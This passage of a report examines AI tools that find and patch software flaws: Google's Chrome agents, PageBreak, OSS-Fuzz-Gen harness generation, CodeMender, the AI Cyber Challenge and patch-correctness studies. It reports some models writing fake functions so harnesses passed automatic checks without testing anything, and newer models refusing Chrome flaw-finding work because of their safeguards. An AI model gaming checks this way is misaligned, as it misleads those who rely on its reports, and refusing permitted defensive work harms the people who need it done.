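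Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports 1,072 security fixes across Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek reported that the total for the year had passed 1,800 by late July. Chrome 152 added another 327 in August.

Google's agents did not find all of these flaws. Outsiders were also sending more reports, and by March Chrome had received more than in all of 2025. Google does not break down the 1,072 fixes by who found the flaws, or say how many a person confirmed. Google's (2026) release notes for Chrome 152 list one critical flaw as reported by "Google", which could mean an agent, a fuzzer or an employee.

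Google's security company Mandiant has another code-reading system, which produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. During an investigation into stolen company code, the system found over 100 high-severity flaws in two days, all verified. The thieves had the same code and could have searched it the same way.

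### PageBreak and false alarms

An agent that reads code can describe a flaw convincingly when there is none. Several maintainers have complained about such reports, and Ionescu said of them that much "looks like gold, but it's actually just crap". Because most code is harmless, even a low error rate can produce enough false reports to make the real flaws hard to find, as with the alarms on a utility's network.

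Google reduces this problem most thoroughly in PageBreak, an agent that looks for flaws in the company's own web applications. Česáková (2026) reports in *Googleův PageBreak našel stovky chyb. Každou musel nejdřív dokázat* that it began as a pilot in November 2025 and has been in full use since January 2026. The agent looks for a way to attack an application and passes it to a validator, an ordinary program without AI that tries the attack on a running copy. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run their code in a visitor's browser, the validator submits a harmless piece of code and checks whether the browser runs it. PageBreak reports a flaw as confirmed only if the validator's attack succeeds.

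PageBreak has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws this way. One was on a Google address that supplies code to other pages. The server copied part of the web address into the code it sent back, then stored the result without recording that part of the address. A visitor who made an ordinary request could therefore have received code that an attacker had altered.

Google says false alarms are close to zero for the kinds of flaw the validator can test. A successful attack on a running copy is better evidence than a crash, because it shows the flaw can be exploited under realistic conditions. But it doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do, and Google has not broken down the 500 by severity. The validator also doesn't catch flaws the agent overlooks.

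Other organisations would find PageBreak hard to copy. *Google 推 AI 系統 PageBreak 自動揪自家應用程式安全漏洞* (何, 2026) notes that it relies on Google's single code repository and large internal scanning system, which small companies lack. A hospital could hardly let an agent attack a medical scanner in use, and might have no spare one to test.

Chrome's agents instead read the source code without running it, on machines without general internet access. A second agent, the critic, reviews what the first one finds, using notes from Chrome's developers on which parts of the browser should trust each other. An automatic system then discards duplicates and runs any demonstration included in a report. Sorting a report by hand used to take from five minutes to more than half an hour, so 1,000 false reports could have taken a team several weeks.

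### Were the defenders first?

Defenders can be sure they found a flaw before attackers did only if it never reaches users. The first SQLite flaw never did, and Google says Big Sleep and CodeMender kept more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, out of Chrome in May 2026. These cases are the best evidence for the first premise, but they involve only new code.

The evidence is much weaker for older code. Attackers could have found Chrome's 13-year-old flaw at any point in that time, and they don't announce what they find. Google's discovery ended any secret use of the flaw on updated browsers, but it doesn't show that attackers had never used it.

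Criminals have also begun to search for flaws with AI. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Google described what may be the first known case of criminals using AI to find a zero-day and turn it into an exploit. The flaw would have let them get past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source system. Google says the attempt was stopped, but the criminals had found the flaw before defenders did.

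In the V8 comparison, about 25% of the specific flaws reported were found by both Big Sleep and Fuzzilli. Groß thinks this figure is probably too low, and the overlap was about 60% in separate experiments on flaws reported since 2023. Both figures are higher than the yearly rediscovery rates of 6% to 20% from before AI, though two Google tools checking the same new code differ from a defender and an attacker working separately. If attackers and defenders with similar tools overlap as much, the case for patching is stronger than it was at the old rates.

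### Do fewer flaws remain?

The number of flaws found doesn't show how many are left. It can rise because the tools have improved, a company searches more, or programmers are adding more flaws. Removing 1,072 flaws would eliminate about 71% of the flaws in a browser that had 1,500, but only about 2% in one that had 50,000.

The overlap between two searches says more. Biologists estimate the fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If few of them are marked, the lake must hold many more. For flaws, the estimate is

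total ≈ (found by the first tool × found by the second) / found by both

Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities in V8, and Fuzzilli found 37. If a quarter of the distinct flaws, about 16, turned up in both searches, the estimated total is about 100. Together, the tools would have found 66 and missed about 35. If the overlap was 60%, the estimated total is about 54, and they would have missed about three.

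The true number is probably higher in both cases. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find, but both tools can find some flaws easily and cannot find others at all. The estimate also covers only vulnerabilities that these tools might have reported in those six months, which leaves out most of Chrome's older code. The estimate is rough, but it shows how much the answer depends on the overlap between the tools' findings, which nobody has measured precisely.

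Google runs its models over Chrome's code several times, because the same model finds different flaws on different runs and newer models find more. A single scan that finds no flaws is therefore weak evidence that the code has none.

An outside attack in August 2026 showed that enough flaws remained to break into Chrome. XBOW, a company that sells AI security testing, built a complete attack in six days, combining three flaws so that a web page could start a program on the visitor's computer. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) says that before language models, this would have taken four people six to nine months, and that XBOW's first attempt took two months. Google paid a $250,000 reward. The target was a test version of Chrome, so some of the flaws may have been recently introduced.

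The time and money that a skilled outsider needs to build such an attack would measure progress better than the number of flaws fixed. If Google's fixes were making Chrome harder to attack overall, both should rise, at least for outsiders who keep using the same tools. XBOW's time fell from two months to six days, but its tools and experience had also improved, so Google's fixes may still have made the job harder than it would otherwise have been.

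## Finding flaws by generated tests: language models in OSS-Fuzz

Fuzzing can find flaws without an understanding of the code, but somebody first has to write a harness, the small program that passes the generated inputs to the code being tested. Since 2023, Google has used language models to write harnesses for its OSS-Fuzz service. Much of the code these harnesses reach is old, and the evidence from Big Sleep is weakest for old code.

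### How a fuzzer searches

Most current fuzzers measure coverage, meaning which parts of the program each input causes to run, and use it to decide what to try next:

1. The fuzzer starts from a few seed inputs, such as ordinary medical images.
2. It picks one and mutates it, for instance by flipping bits, deleting some bytes or splicing in part of another image.
3. It runs the program on the result. Counters that the compiler has added show which branches of the code ran.
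4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise it throws the input away.
5. It returns to step 2, often thousands of times a second.

Step 4 makes the search far quicker than guessing. Suppose the image library rejects any file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes. A random guess at all four is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the code compares the bytes one at a time, a file with the right first byte gets further through the code, so the fuzzer keeps it and builds on it. The fuzzer changes one of the four bytes at random each time and gets all of them right after about 4,000 tries.

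Good seeds help too, since a fuzzer that starts from an empty input may never produce a valid image. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran 14 harnesses that had found no flaws when started from empty inputs. With purpose-made seeds, the harnesses found five flaws.

The fuzzer also needs a sign that something went wrong, and many memory errors give none. Testers therefore compile the program with sanitizers, which add checks that run with it. AddressSanitizer, which Naptime also used, puts forbidden zones around each piece of memory. LeakSanitizer reports memory that the program never releases.

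### Code that no harness calls

A library does nothing until another program calls its functions. If the only harness for the image library calls the function that opens images, the fuzzer will never test the function that exports them, even if it runs for years. Google (2023) reported that OSS-Fuzz covered only about 30% of a project's code on average, although the service had by then found over 10,000 vulnerabilities that maintainers then fixed.

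To write a harness, a person has to know which of the library's functions to call first, which arguments are allowed, and whether the harness or the library must free the memory afterwards. Maintainers are often volunteers with little time for this. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google pays up to $15,000 for harnesses that cover half of a project, but that contributions remain low because the work needs expertise. Google estimated in 2023 that good harnesses for tinyxml2, a small library that reads XML files, would take a person at least a day to write, and that covering every project in OSS-Fuzz by hand would take several years.

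### How a model writes a harness

In Google's first version, a tool called Fuzz Introspector picked out promising code that the existing harnesses hardly reached. The system gave a language model this code and some information about the project, and asked it to write a harness. If the harness didn't compile, the system sent back the error messages and asked for a new one. If it compiled, the system ran it and checked whether coverage had grown.

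The model often invented details that it lacked, so Google later also gave it type definitions, places where the project calls the function, and existing tests. Examples of use seem to help most. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote working harnesses for 50 of 85 functions when given only each function's declaration, and for 64 when also given the right header files and examples of use.

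By 2025, the system, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, had become a group of agents. One writes the first harness and another improves it. A third studies which code the harness failed to reach. A fourth examines each crash with a debugger and decides whether the program or the harness is at fault. They repeat the cycle until they find a real flaw, coverage stops growing, or they reach a set number of rounds.

### A false crash and a real one

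Suppose the image library has an internal function that reads the patient's name from a file. Two bytes give the length of the name, and the name follows.

```c
/* Callers must pass at least 2 bytes. */
int read_name(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char name[64];
    size_t len = data[0] * 256 + data[1];
    if (len > size - 2) return -1;   /* name is cut short */
    memcpy(name, data + 2, len);     /* the flaw */
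    return save_name(name, len);
}
```

The function checks that the file contains as many bytes as it claims, but it doesn't check that the name fits into the 64 bytes reserved for it. A model that overlooks the comment at the top might write this harness:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    read_name(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function once for each input and soon tries an input of a single byte. `read_name` then tries to read a second byte that isn't there, and AddressSanitizer stops the program. The report looks exactly like one for a real vulnerability. But every caller in the library checks the size first, so no image file could cause this crash. A maintainer would have to trace all the callers to find that out. Many fuzzers also stop at the first crash, and if this one does, it never reaches the real flaw.

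One more line, placed before the call, corrects the harness:

```c
    if (size < 2) return 0;   /* real callers check this too */
```

Now an input containing the length 3 and three letters reaches the copying step, so the fuzzer keeps it. Further mutations make the name longer, and at 65 bytes the program crashes because of a bug in its own code.

The three-letter input had already run the faulty line without a visible error, so full coverage doesn't mean that code is safe. Google (2024) reports a case in cJSON, a library for a common data format, where a generated harness found a new vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written harness.

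False crashes can be harder to recognise in practice. Amusuo and colleagues describe one caused by a harness for LibRaw, which decodes photographs. The harness passed random bytes to a function that expects a complete image object, which other functions have to build first.

### What generated harnesses have found

In the first experiments, generated harnesses raised coverage of tinyxml2 from 38% to 69%. A generated harness for OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the internet relies on, rediscovered a known flaw in code that no harness had covered before. In January 2024, Google tried the method on more than 1,300 functions from 297 projects and increased coverage in 160 of the projects.

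By November 2024, the generated tests had covered more than 370,000 new lines of code across 272 projects and found 26 new vulnerabilities, or about one for every 14,000 new lines. These were only about 0.2% of the 11,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix in eight years, but they had gone undetected in projects already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. SC Media reported that most of them let a program read memory outside its bounds.

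The best known of the 26 is CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL. Google reported it on 16 September 2024, and a fix came out on 16 October. The flaw could make OpenSSL write outside its memory, which might crash the application or let an attacker run code. The Hacker News (2024) gave its severity as 4.3 out of 10, so it was not urgent. Google thinks the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that none of the existing harnesses could have found it. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) suggests it was far from the last flaw in the library.

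Google has published little since then about how many flaws OSS-Fuzz-Gen has found. In October 2025, Amusuo and colleagues put the total at 30 bugs and vulnerabilities, only four more than a year earlier. Google's July 2026 announcement about OSS-Fuzz gives no newer count.

Other groups have reported more. Sheng and colleagues ran their own generator, QuartetFuzz, on 23 projects and sent maintainers 42 reports. Maintainers had fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected two, and the other 11 were still pending. The same team then spent two weeks on 58 libraries used in or around Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. According to FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, 472 new harnesses led to 30 vulnerability reports, and maintainers had confirmed 16 when the team published its results. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes another system, which found 102 bugs. Maintainers have acknowledged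 or fixed 90 of them.

Models can also check harnesses that people wrote. Sheng and colleagues had QuartetFuzz examine 586 harnesses in use at OSS-Fuzz for about $720, and it found faults in 53. One harness for OpenSSL called the library's functions in the wrong order. After the team corrected it, the fuzzer found a flaw that had been in an old encryption routine for over 25 years. A faulty harness like this is arguably worse than a known gap, because the project may assume that fuzzing is testing the code properly.

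### How often the harness is wrong

Many generated harnesses don't work. Yang and colleagues took one function from each of 243 projects and allowed three attempts per function. OSS-Fuzz-Gen produced a working harness for about 55% of the functions. Their own system did so for 87% of functions in C projects and 81% in C++ projects. When they ran their system's harnesses for an hour each, 75% increased coverage of the target function and 12.5% never reached it.

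Sheng and colleagues got similar results for OSS-Fuzz-Gen with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Out of 100 harnesses, 64 worked and 33 didn't compile. QuartetFuzz produced 96 that worked, and in ten-minute runs they covered as much code on average as harnesses written by the projects' developers. Both comparisons come from people who built a rival system. All 100 functions also already had a good human-written harness, so the team knew they were testable, which isn't true of every function that OSS-Fuzz is meant to reach.

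When models couldn't find the function a harness needed to test, some wrote a fake one with the same name, so the harness compiled and passed the automatic checks without using the library. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, 24 of the 61 DeepSeek V3.2 harnesses that passed contained a fake function. The researchers now reject any harness that defines the function it is supposed to test.

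The remaining problem is that harnesses can misuse the library, as in the example of the patient's name. Yang and colleagues generated about 1,850 harnesses for 11 libraries and found 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes. Some harnesses called internal functions before the library was ready. Others freed memory that the library was still using, or passed arguments that no real caller would pass.

| System | Crashes | Judged false |
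|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen, tested by Amusuo and colleagues | 4,835 | 3,390 (70%) |
| Yang and colleagues' system | 58 | 43 (74%) |
| QuartetFuzz, before reporting | 81 | 44 (54%) |
| *FuzzAgent*, after automatic sorting | 128 | 26 (20%) |

The systems were tested on different functions and their results were counted at different stages, so the table can't be used to rank them. It shows that a crash from a generated harness is weak evidence of a flaw until someone has checked the harness.

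Amusuo and colleagues gave this job to another agent, which reads the code that calls the crashing function and decides whether a real input could cause the crash. It dismissed 57% to 65% of the crashes that OSS-Fuzz-Gen had attributed to the program. But the researchers reviewed 20 of its analyses by hand and considered only ten reliable. They also ran it three times on each of 200 crashes, and it reached the same conclusion all three times for only 68% of them.

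A filter like that probably throws away some real flaws. In one case, a function in the data library FlexBuffers read the last two bytes of its input without checking that the input was at least two bytes long. The agent dismissed the crash because the project's own program checks the input first. I find this hard to accept for a library, since another program might call the function without the check. FuzzingBrain later reported a different overflow in FlexBuffers that happens even after the check.

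QuartetFuzz instead looks for mistakes in the harness before fuzzing starts. Its agent writes inputs meant to break its own harness, and repairs the harness if they do. With this check and a review of every crash, QuartetFuzz produced 42 reports, two of which turned out to be false.

### Fuzzing compared with agents that read code

In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) say that OSS-Fuzz delivers flaws with a near-zero false positive rate, whereas agents that scan code often produce many false reports. Their announcement is about attaching AI-written patches to OSS-Fuzz reports, so Google had a reason to present those reports as dependable. The claim is believable for harnesses that a project's own developers wrote and have run for years, though 14 of the 586 such harnesses that Sheng and colleagues examined produced false crashes. For newly generated harnesses, the claim can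 only be true after heavy filtering.

An agent such as Big Sleep can be wrong in more ways than a fuzzer because it starts from a hypothesis about the code. Requiring a working demonstration of the flaw narrows this difference, but as with a fuzzer, the input used in the demonstration might not be able to reach the code in practice.

Kilian and Ingram also say that scanning large repositories continuously with frontier models is too expensive for most projects. Generated harnesses have a clear advantage here, because the model only has to write the harness once, and the fuzzer then runs on ordinary processors without a model. OSS-Fuzz-Gen cost less than a dollar in model fees per harness, or $43.50 per project for ten attempts at each of about five functions. At that price, a similar run over all 1,311 projects then in OSS-Fuzz would have cost about $57,000. QuartetFuzz cost about $800 for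 its 23 projects, or $20 for each flaw it reported, excluding processor time and the researchers' work.

The fuzzing afterwards costs far more than writing the harness, so these figures don't settle which method finds a flaw more cheaply.

The low price also helps attackers. Google publishes the code of OSS-Fuzz-Gen, so anyone can run it on an open-source library. A project that nobody has enrolled in OSS-Fuzz could therefore be less secure than before.

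The two methods find partly different flaws. A fuzzer tries combinations that no one reading the code would think of, and it is strongest on memory errors, which sanitizers detect. An agent can find mistakes unrelated to memory. In V8, for example, Big Sleep found that a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings did not work properly. Because the two tools' findings in V8 overlapped only partly, Groß recommends that companies use both methods.

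### A flaw that never crashes

Suppose the hospital's image system has a function that decides who may open a scan, and the programmer wrote "or" instead of "and". As a result, people with expired accounts can still open every scan. A fuzzer could run every line of this function for years, with every sanitizer switched on, without detecting the flaw, because the program stays within its memory and returns an ordinary answer. The flaw that criminals found with AI in May 2026 may have been similar, since getting past two-factor authentication doesn't have to crash anything.

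Amusuo and colleagues counted only crashes, and note that fuzzing researchers generally leave other errors to the software's owners. The owner can write an assertion, a line that stops the program if some condition is false:

```c
assert(!(account_expired && access_granted));
```

With this line in place, the program will stop as if it had crashed when the fuzzer finds an expired account that gets in. Some rules are general enough to use without knowing much about the program. For example, an image should be unchanged after the library compresses it without loss and decompresses it, and two programs that do the same job should produce the same output from the same input. Fuzzing can find incorrect results this way, and FuzzingBrain's list includes one such error in V8 that V8's developers have confirmed.

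A model could write assertions as well as harnesses, but it would have to know what the program is supposed to do. Perhaps the hospital deliberately lets former staff open old scans for legal reasons. An assertion that they can't would then fail on correct code, and tracing the callers, which exposes a bad harness, would not expose this mistake. An agent reading the code could make the same wrong guess. It can check comments and documentation, but if the rule isn't written down, only someone at the hospital can say whether the access is a flaw.

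## Writing and checking a repair: CodeMender

To repair a flaw, a programmer has to know what the code is supposed to do. The function that reads patients' names in the medical image library reserves 64 bytes for the name, so a name of 65 bytes makes it crash. Suppose the file format allows names of up to 200 bytes. Each of these changes would stop the crash:

| Change | What happens afterwards |
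|---|---|
| Refuse names over 64 bytes | The library rejects valid images of patients with long names |
| Cut names off after 64 bytes | Two patients with similar long names can end up under the same name |
| Reserve 200 bytes, without a check | A name of 201 bytes crashes the program |
| Reserve 200 bytes and refuse longer names | Valid names work, and overlong ones do no harm |

A correct patch removes the root cause of the flaw, keeps the behaviour the developers intended and adds no new flaw. Only the last of the four changes can do all three, and whether it does depends on the rest of the library. The function passes the name to another function, `save_name`, and if that also has room for only 64 bytes, the patch has just moved the overflow there. A tester who only tried the 65-byte name again would accept all four changes.

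### Finding the cause

*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's agent for writing and checking patches. The agent runs on Gemini Deep Think models, which reason at length before they answer. It first looks for the cause of a crash with a debugger and a code search tool, because the mistake is often far from the point in the code where the program crashes.

In one of Google's examples, the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, meaning the program went past the end of a piece of memory it had requested while running. The mistake was in the code that reads XML, a text format made of elements inside other elements. Such code usually keeps a stack of open elements, adding each one when it opens and removing it when it closes. This program managed its stack incorrectly. Google doesn't say how, but a program that fails to remove elements, for example, can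 end up with more of them than later code has room for. A size check at the line that crashed might have stopped the overflow without correcting the stack handling. CodeMender's patch changed only a few lines, so most of the difficulty was in finding the right ones.

Another example involved the lifetime of an object, which is how long the program keeps a piece of memory before releasing it. The project generated some of its C code automatically, and CodeMender changed the generator. If it had edited only the generated code, the next build could have overwritten the repair.

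Kilian and Ingram say the version of the agent that works with OSS-Fuzz can explore several possible causes in parallel before it settles on a patch.

### Checking the candidates

Popa and Flynn list five kinds of program analysis among CodeMender's tools, but they don't say which of them every patch has to pass. In the case of the patient's name, the tools could work like this:

- Static analysis examines code without running it. It can trace the length from the file to every place where the library copies that many bytes, and so reveal that `save_name` has too little room.
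- Dynamic analysis observes the program as it runs, for instance with AddressSanitizer. It can catch an overflow that nobody expected, but only on the inputs that somebody tries.
- Differential testing runs the old and the new version on the same inputs and compares the results. Names of up to 64 bytes should come out exactly as before.
- Fuzzing the patched program would probably soon produce a name of more than 200 bytes, which crashes the version without a check.
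- An SMT solver works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Here the conditions would be that a length passes the library's checks and also exceeds the reserved space. For the version without a check, the solver would return a length such as 201. For the correct one, it would report that no such length exists. This covers all 65,536 possible lengths without trying any of them, provided that the conditions describe the code accurately.

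All five could miss the change that cuts names off after 64 bytes. That version never overflows, and it handles shorter names as before. The old version crashed on longer names, so differential testing has no earlier result to compare against. Someone has to read the format's documentation and realise that the library now mixes up patients.

CodeMender also uses language models as reviewers. One compares the original code with the changed code and looks for regressions, things that used to work and no longer do. Another checks whether a function still does the same job. In one of Google's examples, this second reviewer found that the function didn't, and CodeMender corrected the change. A reviewer could well detect the danger of cutting off names, but it might also miss the same problems as the model that wrote the patch.

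A person checks the patch last. In October 2025, Google's researchers were still reviewing every patch before they sent it to a project.

### What Google has reported

By then Google had been building CodeMender for six months and had got 72 security fixes accepted into open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Google doesn't say how many of these fixes repaired known flaws and how many were precautions, like its work on the image library libwebp. It also doesn't say how many patches it submitted, so outsiders can't calculate the acceptance rate.

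Popa and Flynn promised technical papers "in the coming months". As of December 2026, none appears to be public. There also appear to be no public figures on how many of CodeMender's patches maintainers rejected or later reverted.

In July 2026, Google began offering CodeMender to customers as a managed service. It was in public preview, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. The terms let customers test and evaluate it but not use it in production, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. The service supports eight programming languages. Before patching a flaw, it tries to exploit it on the customer's own machines to confirm that an attacker could do so. It then writes a patch, and a language model judges whether the program still behaves as intended. Google Cloud's *Protect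 codebases at machine speed* says that a developer must approve each patch before it enters the code.

Later that month, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. When the fuzzing service finds a flaw, it now sends the crash details and the source code to CodeMender, and attaches the resulting patch to its report. An automatic check first confirms that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the same input and passes the project's own tests. During the beta phase, Google engineers also review the patches. Projects can opt out, and Google sends no patches to those that restrict AI-written code.

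The link covers only memory flaws in C and C++ programs. These are the easiest to check, because a sanitizer shows clearly whether the error is gone. This approach would not produce a patch for the mistake that lets former staff open old scans.

*Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) reports that CodeMender also repairs Google's own software, including Chrome, Android and YouTube, but doesn't give the number of patches. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, the successor to 3.5 Flash Cyber, came out in September 2026. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, the company prioritised fixing flaws over exploiting them when it developed the model. On CWE-Bench, an external test of patching, the model succeeded on the first attempt in 47.2% of cases. A leading competitor, which Google doesn't name, scored 47.8% at a much higher price.

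Google also reports that the model wrote 2.6 times more correct patches for Chrome than the best commercial models. It doesn't give the number of patches or flaws, so readers can't calculate the success rate. Refusals may explain part of the difference. In July, when Google compared how well models found flaws in Chrome, it left out competitors newer than Claude Opus 4.6 because their safeguards made them refuse the task.

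Newer general models score much higher. Google DeepMind lists 71.0% on CWE-Bench for Gemini 4 Carbon, 68.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 67.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the version of the test is the same, the best score rose by more than 20 points within about two months. Google doesn't explain how the test decides that a patch is correct, and other research shows that the method can change the result a great deal.

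### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, gives a fuller picture than Google's figures because the organisers knew where most of the flaws were and also counted the failures. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in real C and Java software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *SoK*, using the teams' code and the organisers' data.

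The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most modelled on past ones, in programs such as the network tool Wireshark. The systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. A patch earned three to six points, depending on how quickly the system submitted it, while an input that demonstrated a flaw earned one or two. The organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from all the teams, and teams lost points if too many of their submissions were wrong.

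Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They therefore patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. In the final, teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

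The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java and six in C. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of those in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. By both counts, the systems did worse on the real flaws than on the planted ones.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. According to the organisers' slides for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a task could be any successful submission, including a crashing input or a verdict on someone else's bug report, so $152 is not the price of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total and patched 54 different flaws (43 planted and 11 real), which is about $6,600 per flaw. That is too high an estimate of what a patch would cost a single user, because it includes the search for flaws and seven systems doing much of the same work.

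Engineering problems held the teams back as much as the difficulty of the flaws did. The second- and third-placed systems both stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that used only basic techniques, but used them reliably, would have finished in the top three.

Accuracy varied even more. About 84% of the patches from the winner, Team Atlanta, were correct, compared with about 79% from the runner-up, Trail of Bits, and 32% from the third-placed team, Theori. Without the penalty for its inaccurate patches, Theori would have come second. Shellphish got every patch right. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, and Zhang and colleagues think its choice of flaws to patch also helped.

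### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave the 63 flaws to two simpler agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across several attempts per flaw, the agents wrote 110 patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Two reviewers read the patches and judged 46 of them, or 42%, to be wrong. One faulty patch produced the wrong colours at the edges of images. Another made part of an encryption program's code unreachable, and a third stopped the crash but introduced a memory leak.

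Newer models do better, but the problem remains. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) covers 112 past flaws for which developers had added a new test along with their repair. These tests check nearby cases as well as the crash. One flaw was in PHP, a programming language for websites, whose `range()` function lists the values between two limits. The function crashed if one limit was a number and the other an empty list. A patch that refused any mixture of types would prevent the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But it would fail the developers' new test, which includes `range(9.9, '0')`. This call is supposed to work because PHP turns the text '0' into a number.

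Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 90% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 61%. The projects' older tests were little help in telling good patches from bad, since 95% of the patches passed them.

Not all of the remaining failures are dangerous. The stricter version of `range()` is secure but breaks websites that use the function properly. Some developers' tests may also check details on which good programmers could disagree.

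*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates patches that leave the flaw open from those that change what the program does. It uses 213 flaws in C and C++ whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. On an older test, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published repairs, which suggests that the models had memorised those repairs. *PatchBench* moves each flaw into a newer version of the program and alters the code around it.

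A flaw counted as solved only if the patch withstood other inputs that trigger the same flaw, produced the same results as a hand-checked patch on harmless inputs, and passed the project's tests.

| Study | Model or agent | Stops the reported crash | Passes the stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
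| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | Average of 11 agents | 83.1% | 45.3% |
| Shen and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |

The most common mistake was to add a check near the crash without fixing the cause. Shen and colleagues describe a case in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a Ruby program passes 15 or more values to a function, mruby should first pack them into a list. A wrong number in the code sometimes made it leave 15 values unpacked. A later part of mruby then treated a single value as the address of a list and read the wrong memory.

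The developers corrected the number. An agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but an attacker could cause the same error through a similar function without the check. And if the first value was a list, mruby treated it as the whole set of values and silently gave a wrong answer.

Other agents removed too much code. One repaired a network analysis tool by deleting the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw, the best agent's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

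These results understate what AI can do on ordinary flaws, whose cause is often close to the crash. The models are also older than Gemini 4 Carbon or GPT-6 Astra. But the agents worked on flaws that someone had already confirmed were real and could be fixed, an advantage CodeMender often lacks in practice. Shen and colleagues also found, through manual review, that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check had left part of the cause in place.

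Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, security researchers at 1Password, reached a harsher verdict in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws from spring 2026, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Chrome. Both models seldom closed every known way to exploit a flaw without changing how the program behaved. The researchers conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to alter a program, add flaws or hide them than to fix them. Six flaws are too few to support that conclusion, especially as the researchers picked complex ones and gave the models incomplete or incorrect information in some runs. The same two models also graded the repairs, with people reviewing the disagreements.

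### Do repairs keep pace with finds?

The second premise is that AI and its users write and check repairs as fast as they find flaws. Writing repairs has become fast enough. In 2021, software vendors took 52 days on average to fix a flaw, according to a Project Zero count that Shen and colleagues cite. Google offers CodeMender with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber through the Fairwind Program, and Flynn (2026) says in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that it produces verified patches in minutes.

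Checking a patch is slower than writing one because people still have to do it. For the 110 patches in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model fees were about $340, while manual review took two person-weeks, or roughly 45 minutes per patch. At that rate, one reviewer would need about 20 weeks to check the 1,072 security fixes in Chrome 149 and 150. Google can assign enough engineers to finish in days, but a volunteer who maintains a library alone has no one else to assign.

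Skipping the review would be risky, because a released patch that leaves the flaw open can be worse than none. Operators who install it are still exposed, and the change shows attackers where to look. If a share *w* of released patches is like this, and a share *i* of systems installs patches in time, the average exposure for a patched flaw is

*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *i*)

If attackers would find 30% of flaws unaided and 80% of systems install the patch in time, patching reduces exposure only when *w* is below 12.5%. Of the best agent's patches that stopped the reported crash in Shen and colleagues' tests, about 16% failed on another input that triggered the same flaw. If agents released patches of that quality without review, patching would do slightly more harm than good. The limit on *w* rises to 50% if attackers would find 60% of the flaws unaided. Like the earlier break-even model, this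 one pessimistically assumes that attackers learn from every patch.

So the premise holds for memory flaws when a skilled person reviews the patch, as in CodeMender's work on open-source projects so far. It is unproven for flaws that don't cause a crash and for patches that nobody reviews. Google calls its engineers' review of OSS-Fuzz patches a temporary measure. Whether Google can safely end that review depends on how many patches the engineers still reject, and how many of those would have left the flaw unfixed. Google presumably has these figures but hasn't published them.

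## Removing whole classes of flaw

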